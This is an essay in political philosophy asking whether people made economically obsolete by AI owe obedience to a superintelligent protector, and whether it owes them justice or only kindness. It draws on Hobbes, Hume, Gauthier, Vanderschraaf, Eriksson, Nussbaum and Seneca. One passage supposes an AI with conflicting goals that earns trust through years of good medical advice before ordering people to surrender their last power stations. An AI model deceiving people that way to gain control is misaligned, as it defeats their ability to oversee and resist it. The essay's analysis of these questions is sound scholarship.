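Hobbes thinks the promise is binding even if it is made out of fear. A man who throws his goods into the sea to keep his ship from sinking acts out of fear, but he chooses to do it and could have refused. Elsewhere in *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that someone who promises an enemy a ransom in exchange for his life owes the money unless a law releases him. By the same reasoning, a hungry woman who promised to obey a protector in exchange for food would have to keep her word.

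In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes argues that a defeated person owes a conqueror obedience only if he has promised it and the conqueror has trusted his promise. Hobbes calls this person a servant, and he promises to serve in exchange for his life and the freedom to move about. A captive held in chains has promised nothing and nobody trusts him, so he may escape by any means he can.

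Even the servant's duty has limits. No promise can oblige a person to kill himself, or to go without food, air, medicine or anything else he needs to live. A subject's duty also lasts only as long as the ruler has the power to protect him. Hobbes knew this would help the victorious rebels in 1651. As Brito Vieira explains, it implied that they had a right to obedience and that the defeated king could no longer expect it. Hobbes left the book's concluding chapter out of the Latin edition, which appeared after the monarchy had returned.

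A superintelligence would be unlikely to lose the power to protect people, but it might lose interest in doing so. Hobbes's rule about when the duty to obey ends depends only on the ruler's ability to protect. The order of 816 covered neglect more directly, by releasing a man whose lord could have defended him but did not. Hobbes comes close to the same result in another way, because a person whose protector had stopped feeding her could disobey it in order to eat.

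Many people would reject Hobbes's view that promises made in fear are binding. Modern courts don't enforce contracts signed at gunpoint. Hobbes could reply that a protector may not have threatened anyone. The Frankish lord had not caused the man's hunger, and a rescuer who asks for something in return differs from a robber. This reply is weaker if the protector's machines made people obsolete and the protector then kept all the gains.

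A rescuer who did not cause the danger can still ask for too much. In 1903 an English court heard the case of a ship that was drifting in a storm and needed a tow. The tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master agreed. The court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200. The tug's master deserved a reward, but the danger did not entitle him to whatever he chose to ask. A protector might similarly deserve some return for feeding people, but demanding a promise of lifelong obedience looks much more like demanding the £1,000.

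### When nobody can resist the ruler

Hobbes's argument about promises assumes that people are roughly equal in strength. He says early in *Leviathan* that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by secret means or by joining with others. Since nobody was strong enough to rule everyone else by force, people had to agree on a ruler.

Hobbes does not require a promise of obedience when the ruler has no equals. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he writes that God's right to rule comes from "irresistible power", not from an agreement or from people's gratitude for being created. He says that if any man had possessed such power, there would likewise have been no reason why he should not rule and defend everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes cites the Book of Job, in which a good man asks why he is suffering. God does not accuse him of any sin, and answers by asking where he was when God laid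 the foundations of the earth.

A superintelligence might be too strong for people to resist, even though it would not be all-powerful. On Hobbes's account, it could then rule them without asking for their promise to obey, and it would owe them nothing. Hobbes usually limits obedience because people promise it for the sake of safety, so the promise loses its purpose when the safety ends. That limit would not apply here, because the superintelligence's right to rule would rest on its power and would last as long as that power did.

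It's less clear that people would have a duty to obey such a ruler. Hobbes uses "right" to mean a freedom to act without doing wrong, and a ruler could have this freedom without anybody owing it obedience. But in an earlier book, *De Cive* (1642), he says that a weaker person who has given up hope of resisting has an obligation to obey because of that weakness. Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked this kind of argument in *The Social Contract* (1762), arguing that giving in to force may be unavoidable or prudent, but neither makes it a duty. He says that if a robber with a pistol stops him in a wood, he has to hand over his purse, but he would have no duty to do so if he could keep it from the robber.

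Hobbes's own example of the captive supports Rousseau. A man in chains can't resist his captor, yet he owes him nothing, because the captor relies on the chains rather than on a promise. A protector whose machines could stop any forbidden act before it happened would also have no need to trust people's promises. If those people are like the captive, they would do no wrong by escaping whenever they found a way. Hobbes might answer that God, unlike a jailer, can't fall asleep. But that would explain why nobody escapes from God without showing that it would be wrong to try.

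### Passengers who never agreed

Most people have never promised to obey their government, so some philosophers have looked for an unspoken promise. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who owns land in a country, or just travels on its roads, has tacitly agreed to obey its laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no real choice about staying. He said we might as well claim that a man agrees to obey a ship's captain by remaining on board, although someone carried him aboard in his sleep and he would drown if he left.

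People who grow up under a protector are in a similar position to the passenger. The Frankish man at least went to the lord and asked for help, and his agreement covered only his own life. The children of obsolete people would start life with a protector they had not chosen. The protector could ask each of them to sign an agreement at 18, but if those who refused got no food, signing would show little more consent than the passenger's decision not to jump.

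Hume still thinks people should usually obey their government, because he believes society could not survive without government, or government without obedience. He thinks deriving this duty from the duty to keep promises achieves nothing, since that duty also rests on what society needs.

This gives a protected population a reason to obey some rules. People with no jobs can still rob and injure one another, and if laws against this work only when most people follow them, Hume's reason for obeying applies no matter who enforces them. It doesn't apply to orders that merely flatter the protector or save it money. It would also weaken if machines could keep the peace without people's willing obedience.

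### Gratitude and fair play

People who never agreed to protection might still owe something for it. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape execution. He imagines the laws of Athens telling him that they arranged his birth, upbringing and education, so he has no more right to strike back at them than at a parent. Part of this argument is that people should obey out of gratitude.

The political philosopher A. John Simmons criticised the argument that people owe obedience out of gratitude in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He thinks people owe gratitude only for some benefits, such as those that took special effort or sacrifice to provide, and not for those provided purely out of self-interest. On this view, people would owe no gratitude to an AI that fed them to keep them quiet. They might also owe none to a kind AI if feeding them took almost no effort or sacrifice,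 although many people would feel grateful to someone who saved their life without any effort.

Even when someone owes gratitude, the benefactor doesn't get to decide what form it takes. A neighbour who drove a woman to hospital can reasonably expect her thanks, and perhaps her help when he is ill, but he can't tell her whom to marry. Grown children can love their parents and still ignore their instructions, so Socrates' comparison of the laws to a parent doesn't show that gratitude requires obedience.

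In *Political Obligation and the Argument from Gratitude* (1988), A. D. M. Walker tries to derive a duty to obey the law from gratitude. He argues that a grateful person must not act against her benefactor's interests, and that breaking the law harms the state's interests. This is plausible for a state that needs its citizens to pay taxes and keep the peace. It also gives economically obsolete people a reason not to sabotage a protector's power stations. But if a protector is so strong that a minor act of disobedience does not harm its interests, the argument does not rule out that act.

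A different argument, fair play, concerns what people owe one another. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), H. L. A. Hart argues that when people follow rules for a shared purpose, those who restrict their own freedom are entitled to the same restraint from others who benefit. John Rawls later called this the duty of fair play. Suppose a protector supplies a town of 1,000 people with 100,000 litres of water a day, and the residents agree to use 100 litres each. A man who takes 300 litres treats his neighbours unfairly, because the extra 200 litres come out of their shares.

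He owes his restraint to the neighbours. The protector has given up nothing under the agreement, so fairness gives it no claim of its own to his obedience. If it could supply as much water as anyone wanted, the neighbours would not be restraining themselves, and using 300 litres would not be unfair. Fair play therefore supports rules that dependent people need to live together, but not an order against criticising the protector.

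Robert Nozick doubted that benefits create even this much obligation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day with music and stories. He thinks that if you have enjoyed listening but never agreed to take part, you needn't give up a day when your turn comes. George Klosko answers in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) that some benefits, such as defence against attack, are indispensable. People may have to do their share in providing these even if they never chose to accept them, provided the scheme is worth its burdens and shares them fairly. Food and safety would count as indispensable. But Klosko's conditions would exclude a scheme in which the protected bore every restriction while the protector could change the rules whenever it liked.

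### Orders that help people do what they already should

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz bases authority on what it does for the people who obey. He argues that one party normally has legitimate authority over others if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by deciding for themselves. The directions should also rest mainly on those reasons. A patient, for example, already has reason to get well, and a good doctor's instructions help her do it.

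Raz thinks such directions should replace a person's own judgement about what to do. Suppose an AI is right about 95 of 100 medical decisions, and a woman overrides it on ten of the 100. If she is right about two of the ten and the AI is right about the other eight, she ends up with 89 good decisions instead of 95. She would have done better to follow it every time, including when she felt sure it was wrong.

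On Raz's account, a superintelligence's authority would vary by person and subject, even if it were right far more often than people. Raz says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. He also makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A woman could reasonably choose her own husband even if an AI were better at predicting which marriage would make her happy.

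On this account, protection creates no duty by itself. People in the valley below the failing dam should follow a competent warning even from someone who has never given them anything. They need not obey a generous protector that orders them to attend a parade in its honour, since they had no reason of their own to attend. Whether they should obey an order to stay indoors after dark depends on whether it protects them from a real danger or only makes them cheaper to police.

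People would also need a way to tell whether a protector's directions were good for them. A patient could check an AI's medical advice by looking at what happened to other patients. She couldn't do the same if it told people to have fewer children, or to hand over the last power stations they controlled, because the results might take decades to appear and by then people might be unable to reverse them. An AI whose goals conflicted with theirs could give excellent medical advice for years before issuing such an order, so its record in medicine would be weak evidence that they should obey.

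## Are people who cannot contribute owed justice, or only kindness?

Protected people may owe their protector little obedience, but that does not settle what the protector owes them. If justice requires the protector to feed them, they can demand food, and a refusal wrongs them. If feeding them is only a kindness, they can ask, and a refusal is at worst mean. Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* (Swedish for "justice as mutual benefit"), illustrates the difference with five people who grow tomatoes together. Each can claim part of the crop. An outsider who did none of the work can ask for some, but has no grounds to call it unjust if the growers refuse. Economically obsolete people would be in the outsider's position, except that they might have nothing else to eat.

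### Hume's weaker creatures

In *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals*, a modernised text of his 1751 book, Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he mainly means rules about property and promises, and he imagines conditions in which such rules would do no good. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother to claim things as their own, just as nobody owns the air. If everyone cared as much about strangers as about themselves, they would not need contracts. When a ship goes down, a drowning sailor may grab whatever floats without asking who owns it.

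Hume then imagines creatures living among people that can reason but are so much weaker in body and mind that they can't resist or, however badly provoked, "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people at all, and the creatures could have no property or other rights. A farmer respects her neighbour's field because he respects hers in return. She would gain nothing by respecting a creature's field, since the creature couldn't threaten hers.

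Hume's creatures may well resent their treatment, but nobody has reason to fear their resentment. Annette Baier, who wrote about Hume's view in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), distinguished a real society from a "quasi-society" in which the powerful and the powerless merely live side by side. Zagorac adopts this distinction in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (2015). On her reading of Hume, justice governs those who can hurt one another, and humanity governs how the strong treat those who can't hurt them.

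Hume's example of the weaker creatures is animals, but he also mentions the native peoples of America. Europeans thought themselves so superior that they were tempted to see these peoples as they saw animals, and they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Hume seems to think the Europeans overestimated their superiority. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, remarks that it is hard to know how Hume would have shown their conduct to be unjust as well as inhumane. The example also counts against relying on kindness, because the Europeans abandoned it along with justice.

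### When people are the weaker ones

The political philosopher Brian Barry pointed out in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people would fit Hume's description if they met a species with far better technology. As Zagorac reports, Barry thought that on Hume's view justice would then lapse at once, even among people. The claim about justice among people seems too strong, since two neighbours could still help or rob each other and would still gain from having rules. But Hume's conclusion would apply to people's relations with a superintelligence they couldn't resist. Families living on rents and dividends would keep their property only with its permission, just as Hume writes of the weaker creatures that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

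Even if machines made food as plentiful as air, people would still need justice to keep land and other scarce things that machines competed for. Without it, they would depend on what Hume calls humanity, a preference for others' happiness over their misery when one has nothing to gain either way. He thinks almost everybody has it, and that it is activated by sympathy, through which one being picks up another's feelings. Zagorac argues that humanity gives the weak too little protection, because people feel it for more people than they help. A man may be upset by news of a famine abroad and still spend his money on his cousin's operation. Hume himself denied that people love mankind "merely as such".

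A human owner with ordinary sympathies might look after mainly his friends and compatriots, and an AI system might have no such sympathies. If a superintelligence starved people, they would still judge it cruel, but neither their judgement nor their resentment would affect it.

### Gauthier's bargain

The modern version of Hume's idea is justice as mutual advantage, the view that rules of justice are terms that benefit every party. David Gauthier developed it most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asks what limits rational people would accept on their own behaviour if they cared only about their own interests.

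Suppose a weaver working alone makes goods worth $60 a day and a farmer working alone makes $40, but together they make $200. Gauthier calls the extra $100 the cooperative surplus. Each would like all of it. Gauthier thinks rational bargainers measure a person's concession as a fraction of the most that person could have gained, and settle where the largest such concession is as small as possible. Here each gives up half, so the weaver gets $110 and the farmer gets $90.

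Now suppose a third person wants to join. She can make $2 worth of goods a day, alone or with the others, and needs $10 a day to live. She may keep her $2, but the surplus would be just as large without her, so on Gauthier's theory she has no claim to any of it. If the others gave her the $8 she lacks, they would have $192 between them instead of $200.

Gauthier accepted this result. In a passage that Sugden quotes, he says that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He told readers who found this intuitively wrong to trust the theory over their intuitions. His critics raise the vulnerability objection, which is that a theory can't be a theory of justice if it denies the neediest people any claim just because they are needy.

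The objection covers more people than it might seem to. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that few people can contribute nothing at all. The vulnerable here are those who contribute less than they need to survive. The letter writer who earns $2 a day and needs $10 is one of them, although she works full time. Eriksson adds that disability depends partly on how a society is built, since someone who can't walk is less disabled where there are ramps instead of stairs. In an economy built around machines, nearly everyone could become disabled in this sense without any change in body or mind.

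### Vanderschraaf's game

Vanderschraaf's *Strategic Justice* (2018) gives the most developed reply. He thinks justice consists of conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that each person does best to follow as long as others do. He notices that the usual account of mutual advantage gives a share to people who contribute and takes it away from people who refuse, but doesn't cover people who are unable to contribute. He argues that self-interested people could include them, and uses a game to show how.

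In the game Eriksson describes, players meet in changing pairs over many rounds, with no fixed end. In each round a player is either active or inactive. One active player in a pair is the provider, who produces a good and decides how to split it. If her partner is active too, he can accept his share or destroy the whole good, leaving both with nothing. If her partner is inactive, like a man in a coma, he can do nothing and she can safely keep it all. Players get their roles by chance, but some are inactive much more often than others, and some may be inactive all their lives.

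The players follow a rule under which everyone starts out innocent. A provider must offer half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one, and she becomes guilty if she offers an innocent partner less than half. Active recipients accept the offers of innocent providers and reject every offer from a guilty one, however generous. So if a woman cheats a man in a coma, he can't punish her, but everyone she meets later will. A person who is inactive all her life never cheats anybody, so she stays innocent, and every innocent provider who meets her has to give her half.

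Whether players gain from this rule depends on how often they need it. Consider a woman who provides in some rounds and is inactive in the rest. Her partner is inactive whenever she provides, so she could keep everything. Suppose the benefit she gets from a share is its square root, because the first half of a loaf matters more to a hungry person than the second. The whole good is then worth 1 to her and half of it about 0.71. If providers always share, she gets half in every round. If they never share with inactive people, she gets the whole good when she is active and nothing when she isn't.

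| Share of rounds in which she is inactive | Her average if providers share with everyone | Her average if providers share only with active people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 29.29% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.60 |

She gains from universal sharing if she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time, a threshold Eriksson reports from Vanderschraaf's analysis of this case. If the second half of the loaf were worth as much to her as the first, the threshold would be 50%.

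She must also have a reason to obey the rule when she could cheat. Suppose she is inactive 40% of the time. She gains 0.29 by keeping a whole good once. She is then guilty, so she gets nothing whenever she is inactive, and her average falls from 0.71 to 0.60. After three rounds she has lost more on average than she gained, so sharing is her best choice if she expects the game to last at least that long.

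### Why share with someone who can never repay?

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) distinguishes three complaints about the theory: that it cannot protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it makes their protection unlikely. Van Schoelandt accepts that Vanderschraaf has answered the first, since a single example of self-interested people protecting the vulnerable shows that protection is possible. He concedes the second, and says that defenders of the theory have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. He thinks the third calls for research into the conditions that make protection more or less likely. Obsolete people would care most about the third, since they could still go without support even if protection were possible.

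Sugden's simpler game, on which Vanderschraaf built his own, helps with the question of likelihood. Before Britain had a welfare state, workers in some communities took up a collection when one of them fell ill. In Sugden's model, one randomly chosen worker is ill in each period, and the others decide whether to contribute. Anyone who fails to give loses her good standing, and with it her right to receive help, until she next makes a required contribution. Sugden then adds a few workers who can never contribute but always count as being in good standing. He finds that people will keep helping everyone if contributions cost much less than they are worth to the recipient, the scheme is likely to continue, and few workers are permanently unable to contribute.

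Suppose there are ten workers, two of whom can never contribute, and that with each contribution the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. An able worker gives in nine weeks out of ten, and in the tenth she is ill and receives seven contributions worth 21. Her average gain is 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2 a week. If she refuses to give once, she saves 1 but has a one in ten chance of being ill the next week and missing 21. Even if the scheme had only a 50% chance of lasting another week, her expected loss would be 1.05, so she is better off giving.

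But the eight able workers could change the rule and stop helping the other two. Each able worker would then contribute in only seven weeks out of ten and would still receive 21 when ill. The average gain would rise from 1.2 to 1.4.

In her main reply to Vanderschraaf, Eriksson accepts that people who are sometimes unable to work gain from a rule that covers them at such times. But she argues that they would gain even more from a rule that left out those who can never work. The threat of punishment keeps people sharing once the rule exists, but harsh enough punishment can make almost any behaviour stable. Vanderschraaf doesn't explain why selfish people would set up a punishment system that makes all of them poorer.

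In her 2024 essay, Eriksson finds only two reasons why people who can contribute might extend justice to those who cannot. They might be unable to tell who is permanently unproductive, or checking might cost too much. She thinks both reasons usually fail, because severe disabilities are often easy to see, and governments already run separate programmes for disabled people that would be simple to cancel. Both reasons would be weaker still for an AI system, which could tell a person from a machine at no cost.

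Other philosophers have tried to show that everyone contributes something. Some suggest that vulnerable people give love, or add to the general trust in society. Eriksson replies that disabled people are no more loving or trusting than anyone else, and that nobody should have to make a richer relative feel loved in order to eat. Others suggest that people contribute by obeying the law. But productive people would give something in return only if lawbreaking by the vulnerable could do them real damage, so the arrangement would in effect reward the people best placed to blackmail them. Eriksson allows that a person might earn a claim to be left alone by keeping the peace, which would protect an economically obsolete person from assault and robbery but wouldn't provide any food.

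Eriksson concludes that Vanderschraaf includes the vulnerable by asking people to contribute only if they can, and that this is a moral assumption taken from other theories. Vanderschraaf had himself made a similar criticism of Gauthier, who lets people begin bargaining with their property rights already in place. Vanderschraaf objected that the bargain should establish those rights.

### Does it matter what the duty is called?

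Sugden agrees with Eriksson that helping people who can never help back isn't mutually advantageous. Two farmers might agree to bring in each other's harvests, but neither would make that deal with a man who could never work. But Sugden thinks a mutual aid scheme could easily come to include such a man. People used to the rule that everyone who is well should give would need only a small step to accept that everyone who is well should give if they can. It would also be inhumane to shut out a neighbour who couldn't meet the entry requirements through no fault of his own.

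Sugden calls the duty to support people who cannot contribute a duty of humanity, and he doesn't see what calling it justice would add. Hume thought a father's duty to care for his children was also a duty of humanity, and nobody thinks that duty is optional. Sugden also points out that in Hume's day the law obliged every parish in Britain to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes.

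Eriksson thinks it matters a great deal whether support is called justice or kindness. Being called unjust damages a government's legitimacy in a way that being called ungenerous does not, and people who can claim a right are in a much stronger position than people who have to appeal to kindness. What later happened to parish relief in England supports her. In 1834, Parliament set out to restrict relief for people who were fit to work to the workhouse, where conditions were deliberately harsh. The poor had no vote, and many voters had grown tired of paying for relief. A legal duty that depends on the sympathy of the people who pay for it can shrink when they become less sympathetic. Still, calling relief a right wouldn't have protected the poor unless enough powerful people had accepted that it was one.

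### A provider that never needs help

Every provider in these games may need help one day, but a superintelligence with backup copies and its own power stations might never need any from people. It would be in the top row of the table, where a provider gets 1.00 by keeping everything and 0.71 by sharing. In Sugden's game it would give up 1 every week and receive nothing, so losing its good standing would do it no harm. Vanderschraaf's active recipients can also destroy the good if they dislike an offer, but people facing such an AI might not be able to.

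Workers now have a selfish reason to support pensions and disability benefits, because they may need them one day. Human owners of AI also grow old and fall ill, but an owner with a private hospital staffed by robots would lack this reason, and a few dozen owners could insure one another without including anyone else.

AI systems might sometimes need one another's help, perhaps after a power failure or data loss. They could have their own mutual aid scheme, with punishments for systems that refused to help. But like the eight able workers, they would do better by leaving people out. Sugden's route from "give" to "give if you can" depends on human habits of thought and feeling. Eriksson suggests that these habits evolved because our ancestors gained from sharing, and because keeping track of who could never repay wasn't worth the trouble. AI systems have no such ancestry, and would have similar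 habits only if training had produced them.

An AI that expected to meet a stronger one might want a custom of the strong sparing the weak. But its kindness to people would help it only if the stronger AI knew about that kindness and cared. That could happen, but people could not safely rely on it for their food.

People who work today could try to earn a claim before they become obsolete. Van Schoelandt notes that justice as mutual advantage includes keeping contracts, so an insurance company has to pay a customer who is now too ill to be of use to it. A worker who paid into a fund for 20 years before machines replaced her could say that the fund owed her an income. Her grandchildren, who never had the chance to pay in, could not make that claim for themselves. Even her own claim would run into the commitment problem, because once she had nothing left to withhold, a purely self-interested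 insurer would pay her only if somebody else forced it to.

### Claims that don't depend on contributing

Allen Buchanan's *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) distinguishes two views of what gives a person claims of justice. If justice is reciprocity, only people who can contribute to a cooperative scheme have claims on the others in it. If justice is subject-centred, a person's claims rest on something about her, such as her needs or her capacity to plan a life, regardless of how useful she is or how much harm she could do.

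Buchanan also argues that whether people can contribute depends on the scheme. A strong man who can't read is a good worker in a farming village but may be unemployable in a city of offices. The change from village to city resulted from people's choices, and a theory that covers only those who fit the new scheme can't be used to judge whether the change was fair to him. This is a powerful reply to any human owner who automates the economy and then tells people that they contribute nothing, because the owner helped to cause that. It is weaker against an AI system that had no part in the decision. It also doesn't help people who couldn't contribute under any scheme, whose claims would have to rest entirely on what they are.

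Subject-centred justice would require a powerful party to accept limits that it could break without losing anything. Gauthier would ask what reason it had to accept them. But people already recognise duties of this kind. A man who privately promises a dying friend that he will look after her dog could have it put down the next day without anyone knowing he had broken his word. Most of us think he would wrong her if he did. Gauthier's question is about motive, and it may have no answer that appeals to self-interest. The duty could still be real, but people's safety would depend on the protector caring about such duties.

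In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum describes what people who cannot contribute could claim as a matter of justice. She argues that people live together for more than mutual advantage, since they also want to live with others and treat them justly. She lists ten capabilities, or things a person should be able to do or be, that she thinks a life with human dignity requires. They include living a life of normal length, being healthy, moving about safely, using one's imagination, forming attachments, planning one's own life, playing, and having some control over one's political and material surroundings. In her view, a just society brings every citizen up to a minimum level of each capability, regardless of what they produce, and more of one can't make up for too little of another.

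Nussbaum's view demands much more of a protector than Hume's gentle treatment does. A protector that gave everyone excellent food and medicine but let nobody take part in political decisions would be gentle but, on her view, still unjust. Her list also includes the right to seek employment on equal terms with others, which would be hard for any protector to provide. In an economy where human work no longer pays, people could use that right without ever earning a living from it.

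The material part of the minimum might be cheap to provide. If it cost $30 per person per day, supplying eight billion people would take about $88 trillion a year. That is most of what the world economy produces now, but less than 0.1% of what an economy a thousand times larger would produce. But to give people control over their surroundings, a protector would also have to let them refuse its plans and change its rules, even when it was sure they were mistaken.

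Nussbaum admits that her theory asks for more benevolence than theories of mutual advantage do, and she hopes that education and public debate can strengthen people's benevolence. She also extends her theory to animals, which she thinks are entitled to a life that suits their kind. People hold the power in that relationship, and most of their animal cruelty laws still allow crowded chicken sheds.

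## Does the will to give back count when the ability is gone?

Nussbaum's list covers people whether or not they want to give anything in return. But most people feel differently about a neighbour who would return a favour but can't than about one who never would. An economically obsolete person could keep the will to give back after losing the means. Whether this matters morally is a separate question from whether it would persuade a protector to feed her.

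### Gratitude as repayment

In *On Benefits*, a first-century work on giving and receiving favours, the Roman philosopher Seneca says that a person who accepts a favour gladly and openly has already paid "the first instalment" of what she owes. A favour, unlike a loan or a sale, is meant to help and please someone, so if it does, the giver has got what he wanted. If he was also hoping for a profit, Seneca says, he wasn't doing a favour at all. He adds that if gratitude required money, bad luck could make a good person ungrateful.

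Seneca considers the objection that gratitude is like a game of catch, in which a good player has to throw the ball back. He replies that if something outside the player's control stops him from throwing it, the game is incomplete but he is not a bad player. Goodwill repays the giver's goodwill, but the recipient still owes something similar in return for the money or food. Seneca cites the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who said a grateful person should watch for a chance to repay like a runner waiting for the start of a race. An economically obsolete person might never get that chance.

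Later in *On Benefits*, Seneca argues that there is no shame in receiving more than one can return, because a poor man can equal a rich man in will even when fortune has made them unequal in everything else. He applies this even to the gods, who need nothing but can still be thanked. A superintelligence might need as little from people as Seneca's gods do.

But Seneca doesn't think people should feel this way about every giver. If a man of terrible character offered to ransom him, Seneca would accept to save his life, but he would treat the money as a loan and refuse the man's friendship. Someone who thought her protector wicked couldn't keep her distance in this way, because she could never repay the loan. Seneca also tells how Socrates turned down an invitation from King Archelaus. Socrates was able to refuse because he didn't depend on the king for food. He said he couldn't return the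 king's favours, but Seneca thinks his real reason was that he didn't want to make himself a slave.

### A return within one's means

The American philosopher Lawrence Becker defended reciprocity as a basic virtue in a 1986 book. Schmidtz (2006), in *What Is Reciprocity?*, quotes Becker's definition, which includes both returning good and making up for harm one has done. Schmidtz suggests the principle "When you can, return good in proportion to the good you receive," which excuses anyone who lacks the means.

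The principle doesn't settle how to measure proportion, and Becker's *Reciprocity* (1998) lists this among the disputed questions about it. Suppose an owner of AI companies who makes $10 billion a year spends $3,650 on feeding a woman. She can't return an equal benefit, because she has nothing to give him that he would value at $3,650. To make an equal sacrifice, measured as a share of income, she would only have to give up about a tenth of a cent. Almost nobody could repay a very rich protector with an equal benefit, but almost everybody could with an equal sacrifice. If sacrifice is the measure, she would owe much more to a poor neighbour who gave her half his dinner. That seems right as a judgement of the two givers, though the owner might not feel repaid.

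She could also pass the favour on. If her protector wants people to be healthy and safe, she does part of its work when she sits with a sick neighbour. People whose work no longer earns a living could still do a great deal for one another, so many of them would always have some way to give back.

### Unable and unwilling

John Rawls thought that even people with a sense of justice will obey fair rules only if they believe that others will too. Some critics object that this would leave people who can't contribute with only charity. In *Justice and Reciprocity*, Lister (2010) replies that we have a duty to share fairly if we have reasonable assurance that those who can reciprocate will.

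Lister thinks the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals. Sharing with a man who would take everything if he could may make our incomes more equal, but it doesn't create that relationship. An able man who refuses to do his part shows that he doesn't regard the rest of us as equals. A severely disabled woman who produces nothing shows no such disrespect, so she has the same kind of claim on the benefits of cooperation as anyone else. Lister asks whether she would do her part if she could, not what she adds to the surplus, which is what matters to Gauthier's bargainers.

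Lister doesn't make every duty depend on reciprocity. People must not kill or torture one another, and they must save a starving or drowning person if they can do so with little sacrifice, even if she wouldn't do the same for them. Suppose an equal share of a machine economy came to $200 a day and subsistence to $10. In Lister's view, an obsolete person with no will to give back could lose her claim to the $200, but a rich protector would still have to give her the $10. According to New Books Network's *Andrew Lister, "Justice and Reciprocity"* (2024), he also argues in his later book that there are limits to how far duties can depend on reciprocity, and that these limits explain why some duties of justice are unconditional.

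One objection is that this still makes a person's standing depend on her attitude. A woman might be bitter towards the company that replaced her and then offered her an allowance. Lister can reply that she only has to be willing to live with others on fair terms. She doesn't have to be grateful, as Seneca would want, and could still be ready to share while resenting the company.

Her willingness would be harder to check. Governments today often check that unemployed people want to work by making them apply for jobs. If there were no jobs, the applications would show only that people did as they were told. A protector that insisted on proof might demand pointless work or public thanks, and people would obey to eat. It would be safer to assume that each person is willing until they are able to help and refuse, much as Vanderschraaf's players start out innocent.

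Infants are another difficulty, since a newborn has no will to give back. Lister includes those who will develop a sense of justice or who once had one, which covers babies and people with dementia. He accepts that his account excludes beings who are completely incapable of a sense of justice. They would have a claim to humane treatment but not to justice. Rawls was more cautious, and thought it would be unwise in practice to withhold justice from anyone for lacking this capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) notes that philosophers have seen people with cognitive disabilities as a "limit case" for theories that base justice on a contract.

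Lister's own reasoning seems to count against excluding people who can't form a sense of justice. He excuses people who can't work because their inability shows no disrespect, and neither does an inability to form a sense of justice. He can answer that mutual recognition requires both people to be capable of it, but that makes it a doubtful test of who gets a fair share. The will to give back reflects something about a person's character and improves relations between people who have it, but it would be a poor condition to put on anybody's food.

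### Gifts that nobody can return

Seneca says there is no shame in receiving more than one can give, but people often feel ashamed anyway. The French sociologist Marcel Mauss explained why in *The Gift* (1925), a study of exchange in Polynesia, Melanesia, the American Northwest and some ancient legal systems. He found that people in these societies had a duty to give gifts, accept them and repay them. At feasts called potlatches, chiefs on the northwest coast gave away or destroyed large amounts of property, and a rival who couldn't match them lost rank. Among some of these peoples, a man who failed to repay could become a slave. Mauss thought that charity in modern Europe still hurt the person who accepted it, especially if she had no thought of repaying it.

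Mauss described how people treat someone who can't repay, while Seneca argued about whether she has done anything wrong. She may be blameless and still lose rank, because others can see that she gave nothing but can't see that she wanted to give. If everyone lived on an allowance, nobody would lose rank among their neighbours for accepting it, but they would all still rank below the protector.

Mauss also suggested a way to think about public support that avoids this problem. He argued that French social insurance was owed to workers rather than given as charity, because they had given their lives and labour to their employers and the community, and wages had not fully repaid them. People could make a similar claim on the owners of AI, since companies trained their models on text that millions of people had written. If they were right, an allowance would be a late payment rather than a gift.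 This argument is strongest for people who worked or wrote before AI replaced them, though their descendants might claim to inherit part of what they were owed.

### What a will is worth to the giver

A protector that helped people only for what it got back would care about a different kind of reciprocity. Biologists and economists study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can help the other or refuse. A player who helps loses c, and the other gains b. After each round, they meet again with probability w. Each player helps until the other refuses, then never helps again.

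A player who always helps gains b − c in every round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who refuses at the start gets b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore the better choice when

w × b > c.

Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3. If there is a 50% chance of another round, a player who always helps can expect a total of 4 points, while one who refuses gets 3. If the chance is only 25%, the player who helps can expect about 2.7 points, while the one who refuses still gets 3.

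For the protector, b is whatever the people it feeds can give back. The letter writer can give back $2 a day, which is less than the $10 she costs, even if another round is always certain. If she can give back nothing, b is zero, so w × b is zero however long the relationship lasts.

Her will to give back doesn't appear in the formula because it only affects how likely she is to return what she has. That can matter a great deal when someone's inability is temporary. Suppose a man breaks his leg, and looking after him would take 10 units of his neighbour's effort. He has a 50% chance of recovering, and if he does, he could return help worth 40 units. If he is certain to return the favour, his neighbour can expect 20 units back. If he returns only one favour in five, his neighbour can expect 4. A selfish neighbour would help the reliable man and leave the unreliable one. But if the leg will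 never heal, the neighbour can expect nothing from either man, so he has no more selfish reason to help the reliable one.

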